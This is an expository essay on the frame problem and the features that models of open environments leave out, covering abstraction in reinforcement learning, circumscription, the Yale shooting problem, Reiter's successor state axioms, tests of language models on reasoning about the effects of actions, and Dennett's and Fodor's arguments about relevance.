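# The frame problem and the features that models of open environments leave out

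## What a model of an environment leaves out

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot or a program that operates a computer. A model of an environment is a simplified description of the place where an agent acts, which the agent or its builder uses to predict the effects of the agent's actions. Every model leaves out most of what is true of the place, and some omissions matter. In 1969, artificial intelligence researchers encountered one form of this difficulty, the frame problem, which was how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later broadened the problem.

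Suppose a household robot has to take a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard. The designer gave the robot a way to represent the cup, the cupboard door and its own arm, but no way to represent spoons, so it has no record of the one in the cup. The robot grips the cup and tilts it to clear the shelf above, and the spoon slides out onto the floor. This example adapts one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, in which the robot does have a record of the spoon and the difficulty is working out that the record needs updating once the cup has moved.

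### States, features and groups

A state is one complete way the kitchen could be at a given moment. A feature is any respect in which two states can differ, such as where the cup is, whether the door is open, or whether there is a spoon in the cup. An action is something the robot can do that may change the state. A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each situation it can recognise.

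A model keeps some features of an environment and groups together all states that agree on them. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020), a dissertation on agents that learn from rewards, represents this grouping as a function φ that maps each true state *s* to an abstract state φ(*s*). The agent receives only φ(*s*), so it can't use the model to distinguish between states with the same φ(*s*).

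The groups of states that a model cannot tell apart get large quickly. If the kitchen has 20 features with two possible values each, it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states. A model that keeps 8 of those features distinguishes 2^8 = 256 situations. Each situation covers 2^12 = 4,096 states, because the 12 omitted features can take any combination of values. If "spoon in the cup" is one of the omitted features, the spoon is in the cup in half of the states in each group, or 2,048 of them. Each additional two-valued feature that the model omits doubles the size of the groups, and a real kitchen has far more than 20 features.

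Grouping states together also affects prediction. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which a model merges two states, 2a and 2b. State 2a leads to state 3 and state 2b leads to state 4, so predicting what follows the merged "state 2" requires knowing how the system got there. The robot has the same problem when it lifts one cup without incident but drops a spoon when it lifts the next, because its model does not distinguish the two situations.

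### Which omissions matter

V^π(*s*) measures how good the outcome is, by the standards of the people the robot works for, when the robot starts in state *s* and follows policy π. An omitted feature is consequential if two states in the same group differ only in that feature and V^π differs between them for at least one policy the robot could follow. The model gap is the set of consequential features that a model omits.

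It is enough to compare states that differ in a single omitted feature, as long as every combination of feature values is possible. If any two of the 4,096 states in a group have different values under some policy, changing the omitted features one at a time leads from the first state to the second, and the value must change at one of the steps. The restriction to policies the robot could follow is important, because without it any feature would pass the test. For example, an agent acting on this model cannot follow the rule "drop the cup if the teapot is blue", since the model does not contain the teapot's colour.

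The definition is close to one of five standards for grouping states that Li and colleagues set out and Abel restates. The strictest standard requires merged states to yield the same rewards and to lead into the same groups with the same probabilities. A slightly weaker one requires merged states to have the same value under any policy, which amounts to requiring that the model omit no consequential feature. Still weaker standards compare only the values that the agent reaches if it behaves optimally from then on, which is enough for an agent that will do so. A designer who does not yet know which policy the agent will settle on has reason to prefer the second standard, because it covers every policy.

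Most omissions pass even that test. Abel gives the example of an agent that must walk down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. A full description records the agent's position both along and across the hall. The position across the hall doesn't affect the best route, so the model can drop it, which reduces a grid of N × M squares to M abstract states. Smith (1985) remarks in *The Limits of Correctness* that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways. Many systems built on models still work tolerably well, so the great majority of those mismatches must do little harm in ordinary use.

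Whether an omission is harmless depends on what people value. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe a robot that pushes a box to its destination as fast as it can and dirties a rug on the way, because its model omits the effect of boxes on rugs. If such a rug lay along one side of Abel's hallway, leaving the position across the hall out of the model would matter only if somebody cared about the rug.

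Whether an omission matters also depends on the policies available to the robot. Leaving a metal spoon in the cup out of the model makes no difference if the robot can only set the cup on a table. The same omission may matter a good deal if the robot can also put the cup in a microwave oven.

The same dependence shows up in software. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents built on language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. From successful runs on each task, they identified an assumption that the instructions never mentioned, such as that the agent could write files to a certain directory. They then changed the environment so that the assumption failed, left the instructions and grading alone, and kept the altered task only if the original solution no longer worked and a revised one did. Across seven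 language models, the average share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent on one set of tasks, from 63.6 to 37.6 on another and from 56.2 to 39.8 on the hardest. Because the researchers chose each change to break a known solution, these figures do not show how often an ordinary change of setting would make an agent fail. They chose the changes this way because an arbitrary one may not affect a successful strategy. Locking a directory, for example, matters only if the agent saves its work there.

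### The designer's model and the agent's model

So far the robot has had one model, which its designer wrote. In practice the designer and the agent each have a model of the environment, and each model can include features that the other leaves out.

An agent may represent features of its environment that its designer missed, which is easiest to see in systems that learn. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that one can read the internal features a neural network computes as a grouping of states, with the remaining layers estimating how good each group is. Nobody specifies this grouping beforehand, so a robot trained on thousands of kitchens might come to treat cups with spoons differently from empty cups even if its designers never considered the difference.

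In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's example, the person who lives with the robot can see what is happening to the rug, but the robot's model does not represent it. They propose that the person rearrange the room rather than change the robot's model. In the terminal experiments, the agents relied on assumptions that they had picked up in training and that the task's author had never stated. When Singh and colleagues stated in the instructions what had changed, without advising the agents how to respond, the agents recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Yet records of the earlier runs showed that agents had often come across evidence of the change and failed to work out the cause. An agent might see an error message, for example, without connecting it with a locked directory.

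The agent may therefore represent features that the designer's list omits, and even a complete list would not guarantee that the agent represents any of the features on it.

### Missing, mistaken and ignored features

Models fall short in several ways that call for different repairs. Sometimes a feature is missing. Smith recounts that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat judged an attack very unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was then in New York. The designers obviously knew that there was a moon, but their model of what might return a radar signal did not include it, and measuring the things already in the model more carefully would not have added it.

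In other cases the model includes the feature but gives it the wrong value. Traffic lights work from an estimate of how long a vehicle takes to cross the junction, and Smith once saw a tractor caught half-way over when the lights changed for the cross traffic, because the estimate did not suit tractors. Measurement can correct such errors, though some do not need correcting. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, used CartPole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Their agent chose each push by simulating the result, and they gave its simulation false settings that it had no means of correcting. The further the assumed strength of a push was from the true one, the worse the agent predicted the cart's motion. Yet over a reasonable range of values for gravity, pole length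 and pushing force, it kept the pole up about as well as before, presumably because a poor simulation can still rank two possible pushes in the right order. Prediction error is therefore a weak guide to how much harm a wrong value does. Boult and colleagues also mention a world in which an invisible pendulum hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it, and adjusting the existing settings would not add that pendulum to the model.

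Designers also leave out features they know about. A program that calculates drug doses, to use another of Smith's examples, would take account of a patient's weight and rightly ignore their taste in music. The judgement that a feature is irrelevant can be mistaken, which is why *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers to details that are irrelevant or merely "believed to be irrelevant". Leaving a feature out can also mean deliberately accepting some harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) considers a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, its users may learn of the problem and decide to live with it.

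Missing features and ignored features both lie outside the model, so both belong to the model gap if they are consequential. A wrong value does not enlarge the gap, however much damage it causes. A list of features written before deployment is complete if it includes every consequential feature, even if the designer decides to leave some of them out of the model. The teapot's colour need not be on the list unless some policy makes it matter.

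A similar-looking fault occurs when a robot's model contains a feature but its objective gives that feature no weight. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, for example, that a robot may register the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that people object to scratches.

### Closed and open environments

A closed environment, or sandbox, is one that designers have built or fenced off, intending to fix what it contains and what an agent can do in it. It still counts as closed if their restrictions have gaps. In an open environment, the designer has not fixed the objects, the other agents and the possible interactions in advance. The distinction does not depend on size, so chess is closed despite its enormous number of positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "microworlds" of early artificial intelligence research as places where the set of potentially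 relevant facts is "fixed and known in advance". According to *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, developers who prepare a system for an open environment can predict some of the new situations it will meet but cannot anticipate others.

Omitting a feature from a model can be harmless in a closed environment if that feature does not change there. In a home where everyone sleeps in a bed, a person is hardly ever lying on the floor at cleaning time, so a robot vacuum cleaner's model can leave out that possibility. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the danger of a Roomba catching the hair of someone lying on the floor became known only after the machine went into use in Asia. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner had caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor.

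Tests inside the sandbox are unlikely to reveal what the model leaves out. A simulation is built on a model, so in Smith's account it checks a program against that model without showing how well the model fits the world. Passing every trial in a simulated kitchen without spoons doesn't show that a robot can handle spoons. The designer can add spoons and much else to the simulator, but Boult and colleagues hold that any collection of worlds that can be generated from defined states and a countable set of changes to them is still a closed world.

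This leaves two independent questions: whether a designer can write a complete list for an open environment, and whether the model gap must grow when an agent leaves a closed environment for an open one. A robot might move from a test kitchen to a real one so similar that no new feature becomes consequential, even though its designer's list was incomplete all along. The model can also change after the move. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped in front of gulls standing in the road because the cars had no information that birds will move if a car edges towards them. Developers later added this information, according to Saisubramanian and colleagues. The addition came too late for any list written before deployment, but it removed one feature from the gap.

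## The frame problem in logic and what its solutions assume

A designer who has chosen which features to model must still describe what each action does to them. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) recalls his 1960 plan to do this in logic. A program would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language and choose its actions by deduction. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes used such a language to try to prove that a person who looks up someone's number in the telephone book and then dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because their premises did not rule out that the caller's telephone vanished while he was looking up the number, or that the other person went out. They made the proof work by adding a premise that looking up a number does not change whether the caller has a telephone or where the other person is. They considered this remedy ad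 hoc and called the general difficulty the frame problem.

### Effects and non-effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem with two actions, painting and moving. Two formulae describe their effects:

- After the action Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After the action Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Formulae of this kind are effect axioms. Suppose object A is red and in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect it to stay blue when it is moved. The two formulae entail that A is in the garden, but not that it is still blue. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every case the premises allow, and these premises allow a case in which moving A turns it green. Both formulae remain true in that case, because painting A still makes it blue and moving it still puts it in the garden.

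The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, each stating that a given action leaves a given feature unchanged. The example needs two: moving an object does not change its colour, and painting an object does not change its position. With these axioms, the expected conclusion follows.

Larger models need far more frame axioms. A model with M actions and N features has M × N action-feature pairs, and every pair needs a frame axiom unless the action changes the feature. Since most actions change few features, the number of frame axioms is almost M × N. If a model has 100 actions and 1,000 features, and each action changes five features, the designer has to write 500 effect axioms and 99,500 frame axioms. Each feature the designer adds to make the list more complete may then require another 100 frame axioms.

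McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, accepted that a designer can write out the frame axioms when there are only a few actions and features. He considered this unreasonable and even infeasible for a general database of common-sense knowledge. He also thought it must be unnecessary, since people who tell one another what an action does don't list the many things it leaves unchanged.

### A rule with open-ended exceptions

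People seem to rely on something like the common-sense law of inertia, the assumption that an action does not change a feature unless there is evidence that it does. Such a rule could replace all 99,500 frame axioms, but it is hard to state in logic.

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion, because the original proof is still a proof. The law of inertia requires conclusions that can be withdrawn. Suppose someone moves a red block, and a reasoner concludes by inertia that the block is still red. If the reasoner then learns that the block was moved into a pot of blue paint, it should withdraw that conclusion. In classical logic the conclusion stays, and the new information contradicts it.

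The designer could write the exception into the rule, so that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged unless it lands in paint. But the block might also land in bleach, or brush against a freshly painted door on the way, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. With a long list, the reasoner would also have to prove that none of the exceptions applied before it could conclude anything about the block's colour.

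McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The reasoner assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the known facts. If A(P) stands for the known facts about a property P, circumscribing P adds every formula of this form:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Φ can be any property that the language can express. In words, if the known facts would also be true of Φ, and everything with Φ has P, then everything with P has Φ. McCarthy illustrates this with a database that contains only the facts that A, B and C are blocks. Let Φ be the property of being A, B or C. The facts are true of Φ, and everything with Φ is a block, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If somebody adds the fact that D is a block, this conclusion no longer follows. Circumscription is therefore non-monotonic, as the law of inertia requires.

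McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the method to the frame problem by introducing a property *ab*, for "abnormal". An object keeps its location through any event unless it is abnormal in respect of location, and keeps its colour unless it is abnormal in respect of colour. Moving an object makes it abnormal in respect of location, and painting it makes it abnormal in respect of colour. Circumscribing *ab* adds the assumption that there are no other abnormalities. No fact makes a moved block abnormal in respect of colour, so the reasoner concludes that it keeps its colour. To deal with the pot of paint, the designer adds an axiom that makes a block abnormal in respect of colour when it goes into the pot, without having to change the existing axioms.

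### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, observed that researchers had studied the technical properties of non-monotonic logics in detail but had rarely tested whether the logics gave the expected results on practical problems. The example in their 1987 article, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, became known as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where they worked.

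The example has four axioms. The victim is alive at the start. Loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting a loaded gun kills the victim, and the shot is abnormal with respect to whether the victim is alive. Anything true before an event stays true after it, unless the event is abnormal in that respect. In the scenario, somebody loads the gun, waits, and then shoots. The victim should be dead, but two courses of events fit the axioms with as little abnormality as possible.

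| | Expected course | Unintended course |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Gun loaded, victim alive | Gun loaded, victim alive |
| After waiting | Gun loaded, victim alive | Gun unloaded, victim alive |
| After shooting | Victim dead | Victim alive |
| Abnormality | The shot ends the victim's being alive | The wait ends the gun's being loaded |

In the unintended course, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is an abnormality, but it prevents the one the shot would have caused, because the shot now has no effect. Circumscription excludes a course of events only if another course lacks at least one of its abnormalities and adds none. Here each course has an abnormality that the other lacks, so neither excludes the other. A reasoner can accept only what is true in both, so it can't conclude that the victim is dead.

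People who hear the story don't consider the second course of events, because waiting does not unload guns. The axioms contain no event that would unload the gun either. But a method that only minimizes abnormalities does not require a change to have a cause, so it ranks the gun's unexplained change as no worse than the victim's explained one.

### Listing the causes of change

Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991 that works from causes. For each feature, the designer lists all the ways in which an action can make the feature hold and all the ways in which an action can end it. Reiter combined the two lists in a single formula, the successor state axiom. If F is a feature, *a* an action, *s* a situation, and do(*a*, *s*) the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*, the axiom has this form:

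F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

The condition γ⁺ covers every way an action can make F hold, and γ⁻ covers every way an action can end it. Under the axiom, F holds after an action if and only if either the action made it hold, or it held before and the action did not end it. The axiom applies only when the action is possible, and each action has a separate precondition axiom that states when it is possible.

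For the colour of an object, the axiom becomes:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d(d ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, d)))

Somebody paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. A is blue after the first action because that action was painting it blue. It is still blue after the second because it was blue beforehand and moving it is not a way of painting it another colour. A similar axiom for position implies that A is now in the garden. In the shooting story, waiting is not on the list of things that can unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the victim.

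Two successor state axioms now replace two effect axioms and two frame axioms. The larger model needs 1,000 successor state axioms, one for each feature, instead of 100,000 effect and frame axioms. Together they must cover all 500 effects, so some will be long. The model also needs 100 precondition axioms, one for each action. It must also state that actions with different names are different, or a reasoner could not rule out that moving A is a way of painting it red. Stating this separately for every pair of 100 actions would take 4,950 axioms. McCarthy describes a method for names in general that assigns each one a number and takes only 100 axioms. The total is then about 1,200.

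Like Reiter, Schubert (1994) worked from causes. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* uses axioms that list the actions that could explain a change in a feature. Schubert tried them on a dozen or so test problems that Erik Sandewall had collected, including a version of the Yale shooting problem.

### The rowboat and the qualification problem

Reiter's precondition axioms assume that a designer can write down the conditions under which an action is possible. McCarthy had already given a reason to doubt this, known as the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, one needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. The designer can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone could still think of another.

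McCarthy illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A standard way to solve the puzzle is to record only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. The model has at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and the task is to get from 331 to 000. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When McCarthy rules out bridges, this person suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. On hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

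McCarthy considers it cheating to add a premise that nothing can go wrong with the boat. He instead proposes a rule that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribes the things that prevent it. If the known facts don't imply a leak, a missing oar or a monster, the reasoner concludes that the boat can be used. If someone later mentions a leak, the reasoner withdraws the conclusion. The same method rules out the bridge and the helicopter, because no known fact implies that they exist.

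A default of this kind lets a reasoner act without listing the exceptions, by assuming that none is present. The reasoner does not search for exceptions, so it reaches the same conclusion about a boat with a hidden crack as about a sound one. McCarthy states that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, we assume by convention that it has. On a real riverbank, he writes, one would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before carrying out its plan.

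His axioms for moving blocks have the same limitation. In the 1985 version, a move can fail because something is on top of the block, the destination is occupied, the block is too heavy, or the destination is the block's own top. If none of these conditions holds but the block is glued to the table, the reasoner will conclude that the block can be moved unless the designer adds an axiom about glue.

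### The spoon and the ramification problem

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of an action. Suppose the household robot's model does include the spoon in the cup, but its axiom for position covers only direct moves: an object is at a place after an action if and only if the action moved it there, or it was there before and the action did not move it elsewhere. When the robot takes the cup from the cupboard to the table, the spoon moves too. But the robot has not performed the action of moving the spoon, so the axiom entails that the spoon is still in the cupboard. The effect axioms alone would have left the spoon's position open, whereas adding the solution to the frame problem leads the robot to a false conclusion.

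The designer can repair the axiom by adding that an object also moves when its container does. But there may be sugar on the spoon, and the cup may be on a tray, and writing a clause for every such case would bring back the long lists that the solution was meant to remove. It would be better to state one general principle, such as that an object is wherever its container is, and let the reasoner derive the indirect effects.

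Combining this principle with inertia leads to a difficulty like the one in the shooting story. After the robot has moved the cup, the principle is satisfied if the spoon moved too and is still in the cup, or if it stayed in the cupboard and is no longer in the cup. Each outcome involves one change besides the cup's change of position, so a method that only minimises change does not favour the first. The designer has to add a rule that moving a container causes its contents to move. This rule has exceptions, because the spoon falls out if the robot tilts the cup far enough.

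A full solution to the frame problem must handle indirect effects of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it must also work when several actions happen at once, when an action's outcome is uncertain and when things change continuously.

### What the solutions take as given

Despite these demands, the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", since researchers now have several solutions adequate for logic-based artificial intelligence. This seems fair for the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed, which was to derive what an action leaves unchanged without writing out each non-effect. Reiter's axioms achieve this with about 1,200 formulae, where a naive approach needs about 100,000.

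The saving comes from compressing a table that the designer has already drawn up. The table has a row for each action and a column for each feature, and nearly every cell contains "no change". Reiter's axioms record only the other cells and add no columns. The kitchen model in the earlier example kept 8 of 20 features. If the robot has 10 actions, the table has 80 cells, and 8 successor state axioms cover it. The spoon and the other 11 omitted features are missing from both the table and the axioms, so the model gap stays the same size.

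The solutions also assume that the designer has listed every cause of change. If the designer has overlooked pots of paint, the colour axiom entails that a red block is still red after somebody drops it into blue paint. The model includes the block, its colour and its position, but its list of ways in which a block can change colour is incomplete. A designer could therefore include every consequential feature in the model and still get false predictions.

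Circumscription is less rigid than Reiter's method, and one could argue that it escapes this criticism. Its rules mention "something" that prevents the use of the boat, and the designer does not have to decide in advance what that could be. McCarthy makes a similar point when he compares circumscription with probability theory, which normally requires a list of all the possibilities first. With circumscription, he writes, "there is no fixed space of all possibilities", because people can add new cases without changing the existing axioms.

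This makes a model easier to maintain, since correcting an omission may take only one new axiom. But somebody has to discover the omission and write the axiom. Until then, the reasoner treats an exception that nobody has thought of the same way as one it has checked for and ruled out. McCarthy acknowledges a related fault in his own examples, some of which lead to the conclusion that there are no ostriches if the facts don't mention any. Circumscription does not address the separate problem of how to reason about possibilities that a model has no words for.

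The choice of features also affects how well the law of inertia works. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the law is justified only if the designer has chosen the right objects and properties. If a model records the position of each of ten blocks on a table, moving one block changes one feature out of ten. If the model records the distance between each pair of blocks instead, the same move can change 9 features out of 45. McCarthy found that the results of circumscription also depend on which properties are used to express the facts, and he compared choosing them to choosing a coordinate system in physics. He suggested that one might prefer the choice that allows the most useful conjectures. This standard helps compare vocabularies already proposed, but it does not explain how a reasoner could tell what matters, which is the wider problem that philosophers took up.

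These objections do not apply to using the methods in a closed environment whose designers have fixed its contents. A simulated world of blocks, for example, contains only the features and causes its designer listed, so it is correct to assume that no unlisted exception is present. In an open environment, that assumption is a guess, and its reliability depends on how often unlisted exceptions occur.

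### Language models and the three problems

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) report errors by language models and relate them to all three problems, even though the models do not work from a list of axioms. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, on English questions about the results of actions. The questions came from three existing collections and covered 14 simple domains, such as stacking blocks or moving crates between depots with hoists and trucks. A typical question described an initial state and a sequence of at most 19 actions, then asked whether certain statements would be true afterwards or whether the actions were possible.

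Wu and Liu compared ordinary prompting with their own procedure, ProRAC. In ProRAC, the language model first extracts the initial state, the actions and the question from the text. It then receives the actions one at a time, and for each one it checks whether the preconditions hold and writes out the new state of every object. Finally, it compares the question with the final state. For each domain, Wu and Liu supplied a description of every action's preconditions and effects. The table gives selected scores, as the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt and then with ProRAC.

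| Domain and task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks: is the action possible? | 96.58 → 100 | 73.33 → 100 | 97.77 → 100 |
| Depots: effects of an action | 79.1 → 90.7 | 58.14 → 44.19 | 81.4 → 86.05 |
| Depots: state after several actions | 73.68 → 94.74 | 81.6 → 65.79 | 76.32 → 81.6 |
| Mystery: effects of an action | 45.5 → 91.3 | 52.2 → 65.22 | 52.2 → 100 |
| Visitall: state after several actions | 80 → 53.33 | 66.67 → 60 | 73.33 → 69.23 |
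| Floortile: is the plan valid? | 40 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 100 → 60 |

Taking one action at a time often helped, particularly with the two larger models. In the blocks domain, where no sequence had more than five actions, all three models answered every question correctly with ProRAC. But the procedure made GPT-4o-mini worse in the depots domain, and it lowered all three state-tracking scores in Visitall, a domain about moving between connected locations. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list of connections in each Visitall question made it hard for the models to pick out the relevant information.

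Some of these figures are based on few questions. Every score in the collection that includes Floortile is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten questions per score. Wu and Liu found errors in the answer key for the collection that includes Depots, Mystery and Visitall. They corrected those they noticed but could not check every question.

They then read and sorted the models' mistakes. Wu and Liu relate some to the frame problem, such as when a model changed the state of an object the action did not affect or failed to update one that it did. They attribute others to the ramification problem. For example, a model might record that a block had moved from the top of another to the table but miss that the lower block now had nothing on it. They class mistakes under the qualification problem when a model failed to recognise that an action's preconditions were met, or invented an extra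 precondition and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to inventing preconditions. Wu and Liu do not report how many errors they assigned to each problem, so their results do not show which of the three caused the most errors.

These tests also match the original problems only loosely. McCarthy's difficulty with the rowboat was that nobody could list all the conditions. In these tests someone had listed them all, and with ProRAC the list was in the language model's prompt. The model's mistakes came from failing to apply a complete description rather than from having an incomplete one. Wu and Liu argue that models that fail in such simple settings are even less likely to succeed in open-ended ones. That is reasonable for these three models, though newer ones may do better. A perfect score would show only that a model can keep track of features that someone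 else has listed.

The invented preconditions count as errors because the domains are closed. In the depots domain, a hoist can lift a crate whenever the two are in the same place, the hoist is free, and the crate is on the stated pallet or crate with nothing on top of it. A language model that added a condition about the hoist's power supply would be marked wrong. In a real depot, hoists do lose power, and a program that identified this possibility without being given it would supply a feature missing from its designer's list.

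## Deciding what is relevant

A program that allows for a hoist losing power takes account of one fact among many. The hoist also has a colour, the depot has a postcode, and lifting a crate stirs up a little dust. The program must ignore nearly all such facts, or it will never get as far as lifting the crate. The relevance problem is how a reasoner finds what matters to a task without first examining everything that does not. Philosophers usually call this the frame problem as well, although it would remain even if every axiom in the program's model were correct.

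### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the problem with a story about a robot called R1. Its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, works out that the battery is on a wagon and will come out if it pulls the wagon out, and does so before the bomb explodes. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has a record of this but never infers that the bomb will come out with the battery.

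The designers conclude that a robot must consider the side effects of its plans as well as intended effects. Their next model, R1D1, deduces what would follow from a plan before carrying it out. In the same situation, it too thinks of pulling out the wagon and begins its deductions. It proves that the plan will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. R1D1 would have found the fatal side effect eventually, but it had no reason to look for that one before the others.

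So the designers build R2D1, which labels each implication of a plan as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it adds each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. The bomb goes off again. The labels keep trivial conclusions out of R2D1's plan, but they don't save any work, because the robot has to derive and assess each implication before labeling it.

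More axioms would not help R2D1. Dennett quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's point that a new axiom can only add to the conclusions a deductive system permits. If the designers add an axiom that wall colour is irrelevant, the robot can still prove that the walls will keep their colour, and it can also prove that this does not matter. Non-monotonic logics such as circumscription allow a reasoner to withdraw conclusions, but they do not determine which conclusions it should draw first.

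Better information about the world would not help either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the figure about the bomb among all the others before the bomb explodes. The problem of induction concerns what our evidence entitles us to believe about things we have not observed. Dennett concludes that the frame problem is different, because a robot could believe exactly what it should and still fail to retrieve the right belief in time.

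The story makes the task look harder than it has to be, because R1D1 reasons forwards from its plan to whatever follows. It could reason backwards, from its goal of an undamaged battery to the things that would damage one. If it has a record that bombs destroy whatever is near them, it only has to work out where the bomb will be once the wagon is outside, and it never considers the colour of the walls. Lormand (1990) argues in *Framing the frame problem* that slight variations on familiar methods in artificial intelligence easily solve the problem of ignoring obviously irrelevant knowledge. This seems right for the bomb. But reasoning backwards relies on a record of what can damage a battery. If nobody has recorded that water can, the robot will pull the wagon outside even when it is raining.

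### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that the difficulty came from the nature of rational belief and that no choice of search method would remove it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anything a person believes may turn out to bear on anything else.
2. A process that finishes in a reasonable time must restrict which beliefs it consults.
3. Nobody can justify such a restriction in advance, because it may exclude the very belief that matters.

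If all this is true, a computer program cannot decide what to believe the way a rational person does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor saw this as a fundamental barrier to any computational account of how the mind forms beliefs. He also called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem", meaning the problem of when to stop thinking.

Fodor compared everyday belief with science, where evidence for a theory can come from any field. Similarly, any fact in a household robot's database could affect what the robot should do in some imaginable circumstances. A robot fetching a teacup can normally ignore its record of the room temperature. But if the kitchen is freezing and the robot is about to pour boiling water into the cup, the temperature matters because the cup may crack. The date is also normally irrelevant, but it matters if the cup is a present that the robot's owner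 means to wrap for a birthday next week.

### Reaching everything without examining everything

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a fast process must restrict what it can consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a web search engine as a counterexample. A search for "banana" and "mandolin" returns every page that contains both words, from a collection of several billion, in a fraction of a second. The search engine has an index, prepared beforehand, that lists the pages containing each word. It only has to compare two lists, so it can reach any page without examining every page.

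But the person had to choose the two words. The encyclopedia points out that an index does not explain how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. A robot with an index of 1,000 topics could look up 499,500 pairs of topics and about 166 million sets of three. Each query is quick, but the robot cannot try them all, so it still needs a way to decide which ones to make.

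Most programs of classical artificial intelligence avoid a search of this kind when they update their records. They use some version of what Drew McDermott, who helped devise the Yale shooting problem, called the "sleeping dog" strategy. After an action, the program updates the records of whatever the action directly changed and leaves the others unchanged. If a model has 1,000 features and an action changes five of them, the program makes five updates and doesn't check the other 995.

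The strategy is fast because the program does not check for side effects that nobody has specified. Dennett says the trouble with an early proposal of this kind is that one never does just one thing. As in the ramification problem, a robot that moves the cup does not update its record of the spoon, so the record becomes wrong. R1 made the same kind of mistake with the bomb.

McDermott defended such shortcuts by pointing out that people make these mistakes too. A novice chess player may have all the information needed to see that a move will lose the queen, and still play it. Dennett describes people who plan how to get a piano upstairs, even walking through the whole operation first, and then meet an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that we avoid worse trouble partly by checking our progress as we go.

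### Whether people consult everything relevant

Fodor held that it is irrational to reach a conclusion without attending to all the relevant evidence available. Sperber and Wilson (1996) reply in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* that nobody ever attends to all of it. Suppose you have invited your grandmother to dinner and decide to cook osso bucco, a veal dish. You remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso bucco. She once said that good veal was impossible to find, but you don't remember this. Your choice is reasonable even though you missed relevant evidence in your own memory. Sperber and Wilson also ask why a requirement to consider all available evidence would cover your memory but not libraries.

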